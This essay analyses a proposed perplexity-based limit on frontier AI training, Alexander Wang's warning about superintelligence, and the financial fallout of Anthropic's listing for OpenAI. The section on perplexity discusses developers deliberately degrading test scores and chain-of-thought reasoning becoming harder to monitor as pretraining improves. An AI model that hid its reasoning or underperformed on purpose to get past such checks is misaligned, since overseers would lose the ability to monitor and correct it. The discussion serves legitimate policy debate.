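Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token.

To calculate it, a developer takes a text with N tokens to predict and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token:

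log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose each word is one token and the model is given "I" at the start. It assigns "really" a probability of 10%, then "like" 50%, then "chocolate" 2%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. The perplexity is e^2.30, or 10, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model that assigned "chocolate" 16% instead would have a perplexity of 5.

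OpenAI's published figures are log-perplexities, although some news reports call them perplexities. Stanciuc reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Other reports give about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The other columns in this table are calculated with the formula. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

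| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

OpenAI tested its models on computer code that it had kept out of their training. The scores are much lower than in the chocolate example partly because code is repetitive and many of its tokens are easy to guess. A small change in the average can therefore come from a big improvement on the few tokens that require understanding the program.

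On these figures, OpenAI has already covered about four-fifths of the distance from GPT-3.5 to the start of Pachocki's range. As scores rose, the models' abilities changed greatly, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and, most recently, results on open mathematical problems. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers would have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities models would have just below or above it.

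### Perplexity as a limit

The first objection was that companies divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, suppose another company's system splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and its model predicts the second with certainty after seeing the first. The model predicts the sentence as well as before, but the total is now divided by four instead of three, so its log-perplexity falls from 2.30 to 1.73.

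Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they were. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to correct. They are right, because a developer can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim still thought it unhelpful to make a competitor explain why a proposed rule was unfair.

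The choice of test text is harder to settle. A company that trains heavily on code will do better on a code test than an equally capable company that trains on more scientific papers. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers adjust during pretraining. A fair limit would need several kinds of text, and companies would argue about the mixture. OpenAI also admits that its own test is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the results is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured them. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

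The most serious weakness is that the score leaves out later training and the tools a model can use. Mowshowitz notes little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In that period OpenAI developed its reasoning models, which were far better at mathematics and programming. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of that progress. Scores began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

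Companies could also make their models score badly on purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who replied to Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could manipulate it by deliberately making its model worse on a known test.

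Stein-Perlman objects more broadly that limiting models does not limit research. Developers could keep finding better methods while they waited below the limit, and a large jump could follow when someone lifted it or a foreign rival stole the methods. He would rather cap how much compute companies use. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based only on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company under a fixed compute cap could still build better models each year.

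These objections leave out an advantage of perplexity, which is that it tracks pretraining directly. Pachocki wants to stop development when developers can no longer monitor their models properly, and one reason he gives for the decline in monitoring is that better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable warning that a model's chain of thought will reveal less, though it is a poor measure of everything the model can do.

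The phrase "and other measurements" is the best reply to most of the criticism, but it works only if those measurements cover the finished model with its tools. Otherwise, a company could respect the limit and still produce a model as far ahead of its predecessor as GPT-5.2 was of GPT-4. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, gave perplexity a more modest role than being the limit itself. She described it as a natural metric to track and build limits around in many possible systems.

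### How outsiders could check it

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its scores from the products it sells, because those models have been trained further since pretraining, which changes the probabilities they give to each word. An auditor would need access to the model as it was before that further training, or would have to watch the company run the test.

The auditor would also need a test text that no developer had seen. A company near the limit would want to score worse, and could do so more easily if it knew what the test contained. With ordinary benchmarks, the usual concern is that companies train on the test to score better.

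Perplexity is easier to check early than most abilities. Developers measure it continuously during pretraining, so an auditor could see a model approaching the limit and stop the run in time. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems usually has to wait until there is a working model, and by then that model may already be dangerous.

Finding out whether a company has a better model that it has not disclosed would be much harder. OpenAI's published results include an unreleased internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a company's best model may not be the one its customers use. An auditor would need to see training runs and records of compute use throughout the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a form of this, in which outside evaluators would be placed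 inside AI companies with access like that of employees.

### Wang's essay

Wang's essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", is much less specific. He wrote it in response to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced the proof and described how he guided Claude through it. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Wang as saying that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison, and that the proof was completed with the help of "an alien mind that we don’t understand".

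From this he concluded that AI models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. The remaining obstacles, he wrote, were specialist knowledge, experimentation and "plumbing", by which he seems to mean the practical work of connecting systems. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of an AI a thousand times more capable than humans in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

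A proof is a narrow basis for such a broad forecast. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, which gives an AI a clear signal of success, while much AI research involves slow experiments with ambiguous results. Wang partly allowed for this by listing experimentation among the remaining obstacles. He also cited two years of advances in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents, according to The New Indian Express's *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

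Wang asked AI companies to prioritise safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress, and to leave what he called the industry's default path. He criticised the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted technology that gives people more control over their lives.

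The essay is closer to a warning than to a proposal for limits, since he did not propose a threshold, a measurement or an agreement between companies. The word "unconstrained" suggests that he would accept self-improvement under some constraints, but he did not say which.

The post got more than 8 million views in its first half day, and commentators on both the American left and right demanded action. Wang then added that the path was "not inevitable" and that leadership mattered. As examples, he said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself.

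### Zuckerberg, Anthropic and Google

In September, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. What Wang wrote is broadly consistent with this, because both of his examples are decisions a company can make alone. Pachocki wants developers to restrain one another, whereas Meta's position is that each should use its own judgement.

Zuckerberg's preferred use of compute would also suit Meta, whose apps have billions of users to serve, while one of OpenAI's main goals is to build an automated AI researcher. Meta doesn't appear to be cutting back, either. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects this year, mainly AI infrastructure. In January, the low end of its forecast was $115 billion.

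Anthropic's position is closer to Pachocki's. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He said AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". Anthropic was preparing for its IPO at the time.

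Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking. One principle is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pachocki, by contrast, would let developers advance at any speed until they reached a fixed point. The speed limit may deal better with Stein-Perlman's worry about research that accumulates behind a barrier, but it is harder to define because there is no agreed unit for the speed of AI research.

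Anthropic has not adopted perplexity as a shared measure. Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers to evaluate what models can do but has not named a specific alternative, and he calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains similar figures for the company. So far, OpenAI has disclosed more about its pretraining than Anthropic has, even though only Anthropic has public shareholders.

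Google does not appear to have taken a public position on Pachocki's proposal. The 191 Google employees who signed the July statement included senior scientists, so the idea has support inside the company. But their signatures are little evidence of Google's policy, because they signed as individuals and are a small share of its staff. Any agreement without Google would be weak, because Google could keep advancing while the others waited.

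### Whether the listing prompted these calls

A company behind its rivals has a reason to want a shared limit, because the leader would have to stop there while the others caught up. OpenAI now had a competitor with more revenue and $105 billion of new money, much of which would be spent on compute. A limit on training would make that money less useful.

An agreement that slowed everyone's training could also let OpenAI cut some costs without falling behind its competitors. The savings might be modest, since it has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute. OpenAI also relies on new models for the growth it needs before its own listing.

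But the idea that OpenAI wanted to hold back a stronger rival depends on which company would reach the limit first, which is unknown without Anthropic's scores. If OpenAI's internal model is the best at prediction, Pachocki's proposed rule would stop his own company first. His figures could also help OpenAI raise money by showing investors that its models are improving quickly.

The dates are stronger evidence against the listing as the cause. Pachocki signed the July statement and wrote his first essay in September. Both came after Anthropic announced its draft S-1 on 1 June, so the dates do not completely rule out that he was responding to the expected share sale. But none of the specific reasons he gave for his concern involved Anthropic's finances. They included OpenAI's own results, the decline in monitoring and the attack on Hugging Face.

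Anthropic had also asked for a slowdown, both before and after it listed. It would have been unlikely to do so if calls for limits were mainly a way for weaker companies to restrain it after it raised a record sum. In his November post, Pachocki links to Amodei's September essay when he discusses the need for shared safety measures.

Anthropic prompted Wang's essay through Alpöge's proof, not through its shares, and Lichtenberg says explicitly that Wang was not writing about the IPO. Wang may still have had unstated competitive motives, especially since few people would rank Meta's models above Anthropic's. However, his essay proposes no rule that would hold Anthropic back.

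Pachocki may have chosen the day he published because the listing had drawn attention to the industry, or because California had sued OpenAI six days earlier over how it monitored its models, but there is no evidence for either explanation. The decision to release confidential scores had also required some internal discussion, so a quick reaction to two days of trading is less likely.

### Whether a listed company can hold back

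The listing may affect what Anthropic does about limits more than it affected its rivals' reasons for proposing them. Shareholders usually want growth, and a company that delays a model gives up sales. Altman made a similar point in September, when he said OpenAI wanted to make some decisions without the pressure of being newly public.

Anthropic has some legal protection because it is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. Courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome. A board that delayed a dangerous model could therefore defend itself even if the delay cost shareholders a lot of money.

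The same law does not require the board to delay anything. A shareholder can sue over how directors strike the balance, and listing makes this easier. Shareholders who sue at a private company must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be about $30 billion of Anthropic at its offer price, while $2 million worth is enough at a listed company. The people who would suffer most from an unsafe model cannot sue this way unless they own shares.

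Investors also have little power to replace the people in charge, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote and the trust has power over the board. Shareholders who bought after reading the S-1's warning about catastrophic AI incidents would find it harder to claim they weren't told why Anthropic might slow down.

These arrangements protect the board from votes and lawsuits, but not from a falling share price. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more later. It must also keep paying for the compute it has committed to, whether or not it releases new models. That obligation existed before the listing and may restrict Anthropic more than its shareholders do.

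The IPO money makes a delay easier for Anthropic to afford. If a delay wiped out a quarter's growth equal to the third quarter's $5.4 billion, the sales lost that quarter would be about 5% of what Anthropic had just raised. A long pause would cost much more, particularly if customers moved to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. A shared limit would help in that case.

One small test came on 30 November, when Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. Anthropic's shares rose sharply that day, so investors were evidently not alarmed, but their reaction to the delay can't be separated from the effects of the index funds' buying and the cryptography news. Anthropic may also have decided on the delay before it had any public shareholders, in which case the episode shows only that a listed company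 can admit to delaying training.

Meta has been listed since 2012 and still postponed Muse for months. But Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, and its advertising business covers its costs even when a model is late. Anthropic's founders have similar control, though the company has no second business to fall back on.

OpenAI faces financial pressure even as a private company. It has to keep persuading investors to cover its losses, and they want growth as much as public shareholders do. In late 2026, Anthropic roughly covered its operating costs and had already raised its money, so it could probably delay a model more easily than OpenAI could.

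## December 2026: whether OpenAI can list without a fall in its valuation

OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, and Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing has made them harder to win over. He is the author of a book on technology investing and wrote for Fortune as an outside contributor, so his article of 4 December is one analyst's opinion. He thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", which works like this:

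1. Anthropic now has public accounts and a public share price, so anyone thinking of buying OpenAI shares will compare the two companies.
2. OpenAI has less revenue and much larger losses, so investors will choose it only at a heavy discount.
3. A listing would therefore value OpenAI far below the $1.25 trillion of its latest private round.
4. At that valuation OpenAI would raise comparatively little cash, and would look less like a leader in AI.
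5. OpenAI therefore stays private, where it has less access to capital than Anthropic, and struggles to catch up.

Pejic implies the last step more than he states it. Forlini (2026) was more hopeful in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, which the same magazine published that day. She noted that Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price, and thought this could be a good sign for OpenAI if the company sorted out its problems and timed its listing well.

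### Investors' comparisons with Anthropic

There is good evidence that investors compare the two companies and that OpenAI expected them to. In October, sources told Reuters that OpenAI wanted to close its private round before investors could compare its figures with Anthropic's disclosures, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*.

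OpenAI had not closed its $20 billion round by early December, when the Financial Times reported that the company had given investors more time to commit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cites the newspaper's figure of about $11 billion secured, less than the $15 billion CNBC had reported in November. The Financial Times may have been counting only the first instalment.

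One investor in both companies told the newspaper that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). This is the most direct testimony so far that the listing itself hurt OpenAI, but it is one anonymous opinion, and the investor is not reported to have put less money into OpenAI as a result. Landymore also describes a general downturn in AI shares and worry about new regulation after the Democrats' midterm gains, either of which could have put investors off.

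Two investors said OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" in price.

That complaint made sense at Anthropic's offer price, when OpenAI's private valuation was about 17% lower than Anthropic's, but it was out of date by the time it appeared. The Financial Times said Anthropic had listed at $1.5 trillion and now traded at $1.4 trillion, but the shares had risen by 28% since the offer. The newspaper had probably used the fuller share count for the first figure and the smaller one for the second. On the fuller count, OpenAI was about 35% below Anthropic on 30 November and 42% below on 4 December.

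### How a down round hurts

Selling new shares dilutes existing owners, meaning that each of them ends up with a smaller fraction of the company. The new investors' fraction is:

money raised ÷ (pre-money valuation + money raised)

If OpenAI raised $50 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, existing owners would give up 3.8% of the company. At $850 billion, they would give up 5.6%. The extra dilution is unwelcome, but it would be a poor reason to refuse money the company needed.

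The formula also helps test Pejic's claim that a poor valuation would bring in little cash. Anthropic's IPO and private placement together sold about 7% of the company. If OpenAI sold the same fraction, it would raise around $96 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $66 billion at $850 billion. The lower sum would still cover the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027, with $26 billion left over. A listing could also release Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

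Dilution gets worse for other shareholders if earlier investors have negotiated protection against a lower price. Under a full ratchet, the company treats those investors as if they had paid the new price and gives them extra shares to match. An investor who paid $100 for one share would receive a second one free if the company later sold shares at $50.

A weighted-average clause is milder, because it takes account of how many cheap shares the company sells:

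adjusted price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

Here A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually buys. Suppose a company with 1,000 shares raises $10,000 at $50 a share, after an earlier round at $100. B is 100 and C is 200, so the adjusted price is $91.67. The earlier investor ends up with 1.09 shares for each one bought, compared with two under the full ratchet. Some investors also negotiate for extra shares if the company lists below a certain price, or for the right to block such a listing.

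OpenAI has not published its terms, but protecting its newest investors would probably cost little because they own so little of the company. If they have paid in $15 billion, their shares would be worth about $10 billion at a listing valuation of $850 billion. Compensating them in full would take around $5 billion of new shares, or 0.6% of the company. The cost would rise sharply if OpenAI listed below its March valuation of $852 billion, because investors committed $122 billion in that round. If all that money carried full protection, a listing at $700 billion would cost the other owners about 3% of the company.

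Employees can lose a larger proportion of what they own. A share option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, normally its value when the company granted the option. An option to buy at $100 is not worth using while the shares trade at $70, and the employee may leave for a competitor whose shares are rising. Employees who receive shares outright still own something of value, but the company has to give them more shares to provide the same pay. OpenAI's share-based pay of $2.6 billion a quarter comes to 0.8% of the company a year at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and 1.2% at $850 billion. Most of its longer-serving staff would still have gained, because OpenAI's valuation was much lower when they joined.

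A down round could also weaken OpenAI's backers. SoftBank's stake of about 13% is worth roughly $160 billion at the latest private valuation. At a valuation of $850 billion, it would be worth $110 billion, a drop that would matter to SoftBank's lenders.

### What Anthropic's price implies for OpenAI

Valuing OpenAI at Anthropic's multiple of revenue gives a rough test of Pejic's claim about the price. The results are only illustrative, because investors also consider growth, costs and risk.

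Third-quarter revenue, annualised, was $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualised revenue. The same multiple would value OpenAI at $880 billion, 30% below its private valuation, which supports Pejic's argument. But by 4 December Anthropic's shares had risen enough to lift the multiple to about 32, which would value OpenAI at $1.28 trillion. On the day Pejic's article appeared, this method therefore no longer implied a down round, at least before any discount for OpenAI's losses.

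Anthropic's shares did not close above the break-even price of about $118 until December. With so few shares trading, the price could easily fall back below that level before OpenAI lists. Pejic wrote that Anthropic's failure to "shoot through the roof" had left investors with a cautious reference point, but that description was becoming hard to defend after the shares had gained 45%.

The calculation so far also does not adjust for the companies' different ways of counting sales through cloud partners. Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by about 36%, to $54 billion. The table shows the effect of this adjustment and adds a 20% discount for OpenAI's losses.

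| Implied value of OpenAI | Anthropic at its offer price (22 times revenue) | Anthropic on 4 December (32 times revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own revenue count | $880 billion | $1.28 trillion |
| OpenAI's own count, less 20% | $700 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| Anthropic's method of counting | $1.20 trillion | $1.74 trillion |
| Anthropic's method, less 20% | $960 billion | $1.39 trillion |

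Only three of the eight values are above $1.25 trillion, and all three depend on Anthropic's December share price. The figures based on Anthropic's method are the fairer comparison, though the 36% adjustment comes from a single pair of leaked numbers. Converting Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's method instead, assuming cloud companies keep 30% of their sales, gives OpenAI a value of about $1.03 trillion at Anthropic's offer price and $1.49 trillion at its 4 December price.

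### The discount for losses

Pejic is right that OpenAI should sell at a lower multiple than Anthropic. An investor in a company that spends twice its revenue must expect it to issue many more shares before it makes a profit. It is much less clear how large the discount should be.

OpenAI's cash forecasts offer a rough guide to the size of the discount. Dina cites a July presentation in which the company forecast negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting all of that from an implied value of $1.28 trillion gives a discount of 22%. This may be too large, since OpenAI has already raised a good part of the money and Anthropic has enormous bills of its own. It may also be too small, because OpenAI has spent more this year than it planned.

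At the December share price, and with revenue counted OpenAI's way, a 2% discount would lower OpenAI's implied value to $1.25 trillion. With revenue counted Anthropic's way, the discount would have to reach 28% to do the same. Pejic's "very heavy discount" would produce a down round in either case if it meant a third or more, but he gives no figure, and the loss ratio of 24 he cites is a poor guide to value.

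Investors have also paid high prices for companies with large losses when they believed revenue would outgrow costs. Anthropic lost more than $1.70 for every dollar of sales in 2025, yet private investors valued it at $965 billion by May 2026. The discount will therefore depend heavily on whether OpenAI keeps growing.

### Whether $1.25 trillion is the right benchmark

A listing at $1 trillion would be a down round, 20% below OpenAI's latest valuation. It would still be 17% above March's valuation of $852 billion and meet the target Altman reportedly set in June. Seven of the eight values in the table are above March's valuation.

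The March price is the more useful benchmark for most owners. Investors who paid the $1.25 trillion price own about 1% of OpenAI, while those who committed money in March account for about 14%. Most earlier backers paid less. At a $1 trillion valuation, nearly all owners would have a gain on paper, and OpenAI could probably afford to compensate the few who would not.

The higher figure matters more for OpenAI's reputation. Customers signing long contracts and engineers choosing an employer would read that the company had lost a fifth of its value while Anthropic's had risen. OpenAI helped create this problem by raising a fairly small amount at a high valuation shortly before it planned to list. If it had waited, a $1 trillion IPO would have counted as a success.

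### OpenAI's revenue in October and November

The case for a high valuation weakened on 3 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, as Forlini relays.

The forecast is consistent with an earlier report in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) that OpenAI expected in October to reach annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. This prediction is separate from the $70 billion that Axios mistakenly reported in September as OpenAI's current rate. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have reached about $62.6 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% below that.

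A flat November is consistent with the third quarter, when revenue rose nearly 50%. As an illustration that fits the published totals, monthly revenue of $2.5 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September would add up to $10 billion, and September's figure would annualise to $50 billion. If revenue then stayed at September's level, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third.

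OpenAI's own expectations are close to this. It has told investors to expect nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter and $35 billion for the year, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The company can therefore meet its 2026 forecast almost without growing. The slowdown would show up in the first quarter of 2027. OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of that year, so investors could see a quarter with no growth while deciding whether to buy.

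The measure is uncertain. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. The figure for both months is also only "roughly $50 billion", so it could have risen or fallen by a few per cent between them.

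The Journal's sources mostly blame the weak reception of GPT-6.2, which some early testers disliked. 虎嗅网 puts GPT-6.2's share of API spending at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, almost seven weeks into a flat period that lasted less than nine, so the model cannot explain why October was flat. October may have been flat because OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons in late September, which left customers with no new top model to spend more on. Price cuts could also have held revenue down while usage grew. None of the reports mentions customers leaving OpenAI because Anthropic had gone public.

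Some parts of the business were still growing. ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users by 2 December, about twice the number OpenAI reported in March. Advertising revenue had reached $3 billion a year, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report. OpenAI told Forlini that its business was growing rapidly and becoming more diversified, and that its enterprise revenue rate had doubled in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure does not address the report about October and November.

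The forecast for 2027 now looks very ambitious. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. To reach that from an annual rate of $50 billion in December, it would have to increase monthly revenue by about 11% every month, ending 2027 at an annual rate of around $175 billion. OpenAI grew faster than that in August and September, but it has not sustained such growth for a year.

### How long OpenAI can stay private

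OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is the money a company spends minus the money it takes in. In February, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion for 2026. The article attributes the increase mainly to computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

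However, OpenAI had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September. If it burned about $14 billion in the fourth quarter, its average for that quarter and the previous two, and received $11 billion from the new round, it would start 2027 with around $127 billion. That would last about three years at the forecast burn rate.

However, the forecast assumes that revenue triples. It implies that OpenAI will spend about $145 billion in 2027, up from $80 billion this year. If OpenAI spent that much and revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would burn $95 billion that year, and its cash would last about 16 months. It would surely cut spending before then. Even without cuts, it could skip a listing in early 2027, so Pejic's trap would close slowly.

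### Other ways to raise money

Borrowing would let OpenAI raise money without setting a new share price. But OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, as Dina notes. If it borrowed $30 billion at an illustrative 10%, it would pay $3 billion a year in interest, as much as its advertising now brings in. Because OpenAI spends more cash than it brings in, it would also have to repay the loan with money from new investors or lenders.

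Convertible notes, which Anthropic used before its own listing, might suit OpenAI better. For example, a lender could agree to receive shares at 20% below the eventual listing price, so that $100 of debt became $125 of shares. This would let OpenAI raise money without agreeing on a valuation now. The notes would still dilute existing owners, and more heavily if the listing price were low.

Suppliers have a strong reason to help, because OpenAI has promised to spend about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade. They could accept later payment or invest in the company, as Amazon and Nvidia already have. However, their shares fall when OpenAI disappoints. On 4 December CoreWeave fell by 12% and Nvidia by 8%, although Nvidia's fall also followed Jensen Huang's hearing in the Senate. A supplier that lends to OpenAI could lose both the loan and future sales if OpenAI fails.

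Wealthy individuals seem unlikely to fill the gap. Faisal reports that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest in the round, and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting". Other advisers may have had more success, but individuals would have to invest enormous sums to pay for a year of OpenAI's spending.

Cutting the planned increase in spending would help most. If OpenAI's spending rose by half as much as its forecasts imply, to about $112 billion, it could keep its cash burn at $40 billion with $72 billion of revenue. That is still double this year's revenue but far more achievable than $105 billion. But OpenAI has already signed contracts for much of the compute, and it needs some of that compute to train the models that are supposed to restore its growth.

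### OpenAI's case for waiting

OpenAI says it is in no hurry. At an event on 16 November, Sarah Friar said that Anthropic's listing was good for the industry and for OpenAI, and that OpenAI did not mind being second. *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar called the private round unplanned and opportunistic, and said investors approached OpenAI after a publication wrongly reported that it was raising money. The round may have begun that way, but OpenAI would have had little reason to extend the deadline and press its existing investors if it did not need the money.

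Altman repeated that being public had "real downsides" during a volatile period when big safety decisions had to be made. Asked whether OpenAI might end up like Lyft, which fell far behind Uber in ride-hailing, he said he was not worried. Lyft went public before Uber, so the comparison is little help to investors in judging whether the order of listings matters. A Financial Times newsletter also called it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

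Waiting could raise OpenAI's valuation, but growth alone may not be enough. OpenAI's revenue was 59% of Anthropic's in the third quarter, so if investors applied the same revenue multiple to both companies, OpenAI would be worth 59% as much. If both companies' revenue grew by 50% and Anthropic's valuation did not change, OpenAI's implied valuation would not change either. To raise it, OpenAI has to outgrow Anthropic, reduce its losses enough to earn a higher multiple, or list while Anthropic's shares are expensive. Only the third option was possible in early December, and OpenAI was not ready to list.

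## December 2026: whether the frontier is now a race between Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's valuation problem leads Pejic to claim that frontier AI has become "a de facto two-horse race" between Anthropic and Google. He argues that money buys better models, and that Anthropic can now raise it more easily than OpenAI. He adds that Anthropic already leads among businesses, and that Google's chips, cloud and enormous reach will outlast ChatGPT's lead among consumers.

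All three are reasons to expect OpenAI to fall behind. In late November its models had not.

### How the models compare

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. Developers can't see the questions or the answers for 60% of the score, which makes it hard to train a model for the test.

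The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a second ranking, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 very hard tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 19.3% |
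| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | – |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | – |

The scores for Fable and Neon are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Astra's score is calculated from the 5-point gain over its predecessor reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kimi's score dates from October. Muse Wonder's dates from early November and does not cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

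OpenAI therefore ranks second on one list and first on the other, ahead of Google on both. Its lead over Anthropic on GDPx is small. If every task counts equally, Astra solved about 40 of the 206 and Fable about 34, while Carbon solved about 22. Safety filters stopped Astra and Fable from attempting some tasks. When Kan and colleagues left out the three fields where this happened and gave credit for partial answers, OpenAI still came first.

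Pejic's pairing fits coding best. In late October, Carbon was second only to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at running coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's new Astra did no better on this test than the old Astra, while Google's Neon scored 59, one point above Fable. OpenAI's weakness in coding could be expensive, because engineering teams are the biggest business customers for AI.

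The lead changed hands several times before Anthropic listed. On 30 September, Google returned to the top three developers when its Gemini 4 Argon tied with OpenAI's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led when Artificial Analysis introduced its current set of tests on 27 October, and Google's Carbon took first place the next day. Fable had passed Carbon by 17 November. Anthropic received the IPO money too late to fund any model in the table.

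Small gaps in these rankings deserve little weight. Argon and OpenAI's Astra tied at 53 on the old tests, but Astra led 57 to 50 on the new ones. The three-point gap between Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra could easily disappear if the tests changed again.

### Whether money buys better models

Pejic writes that "cash often translates linearly to model quality". A weaker version of this claim is clearly right. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, that the industry is spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models. Very few companies can pay a meaningful part of that.

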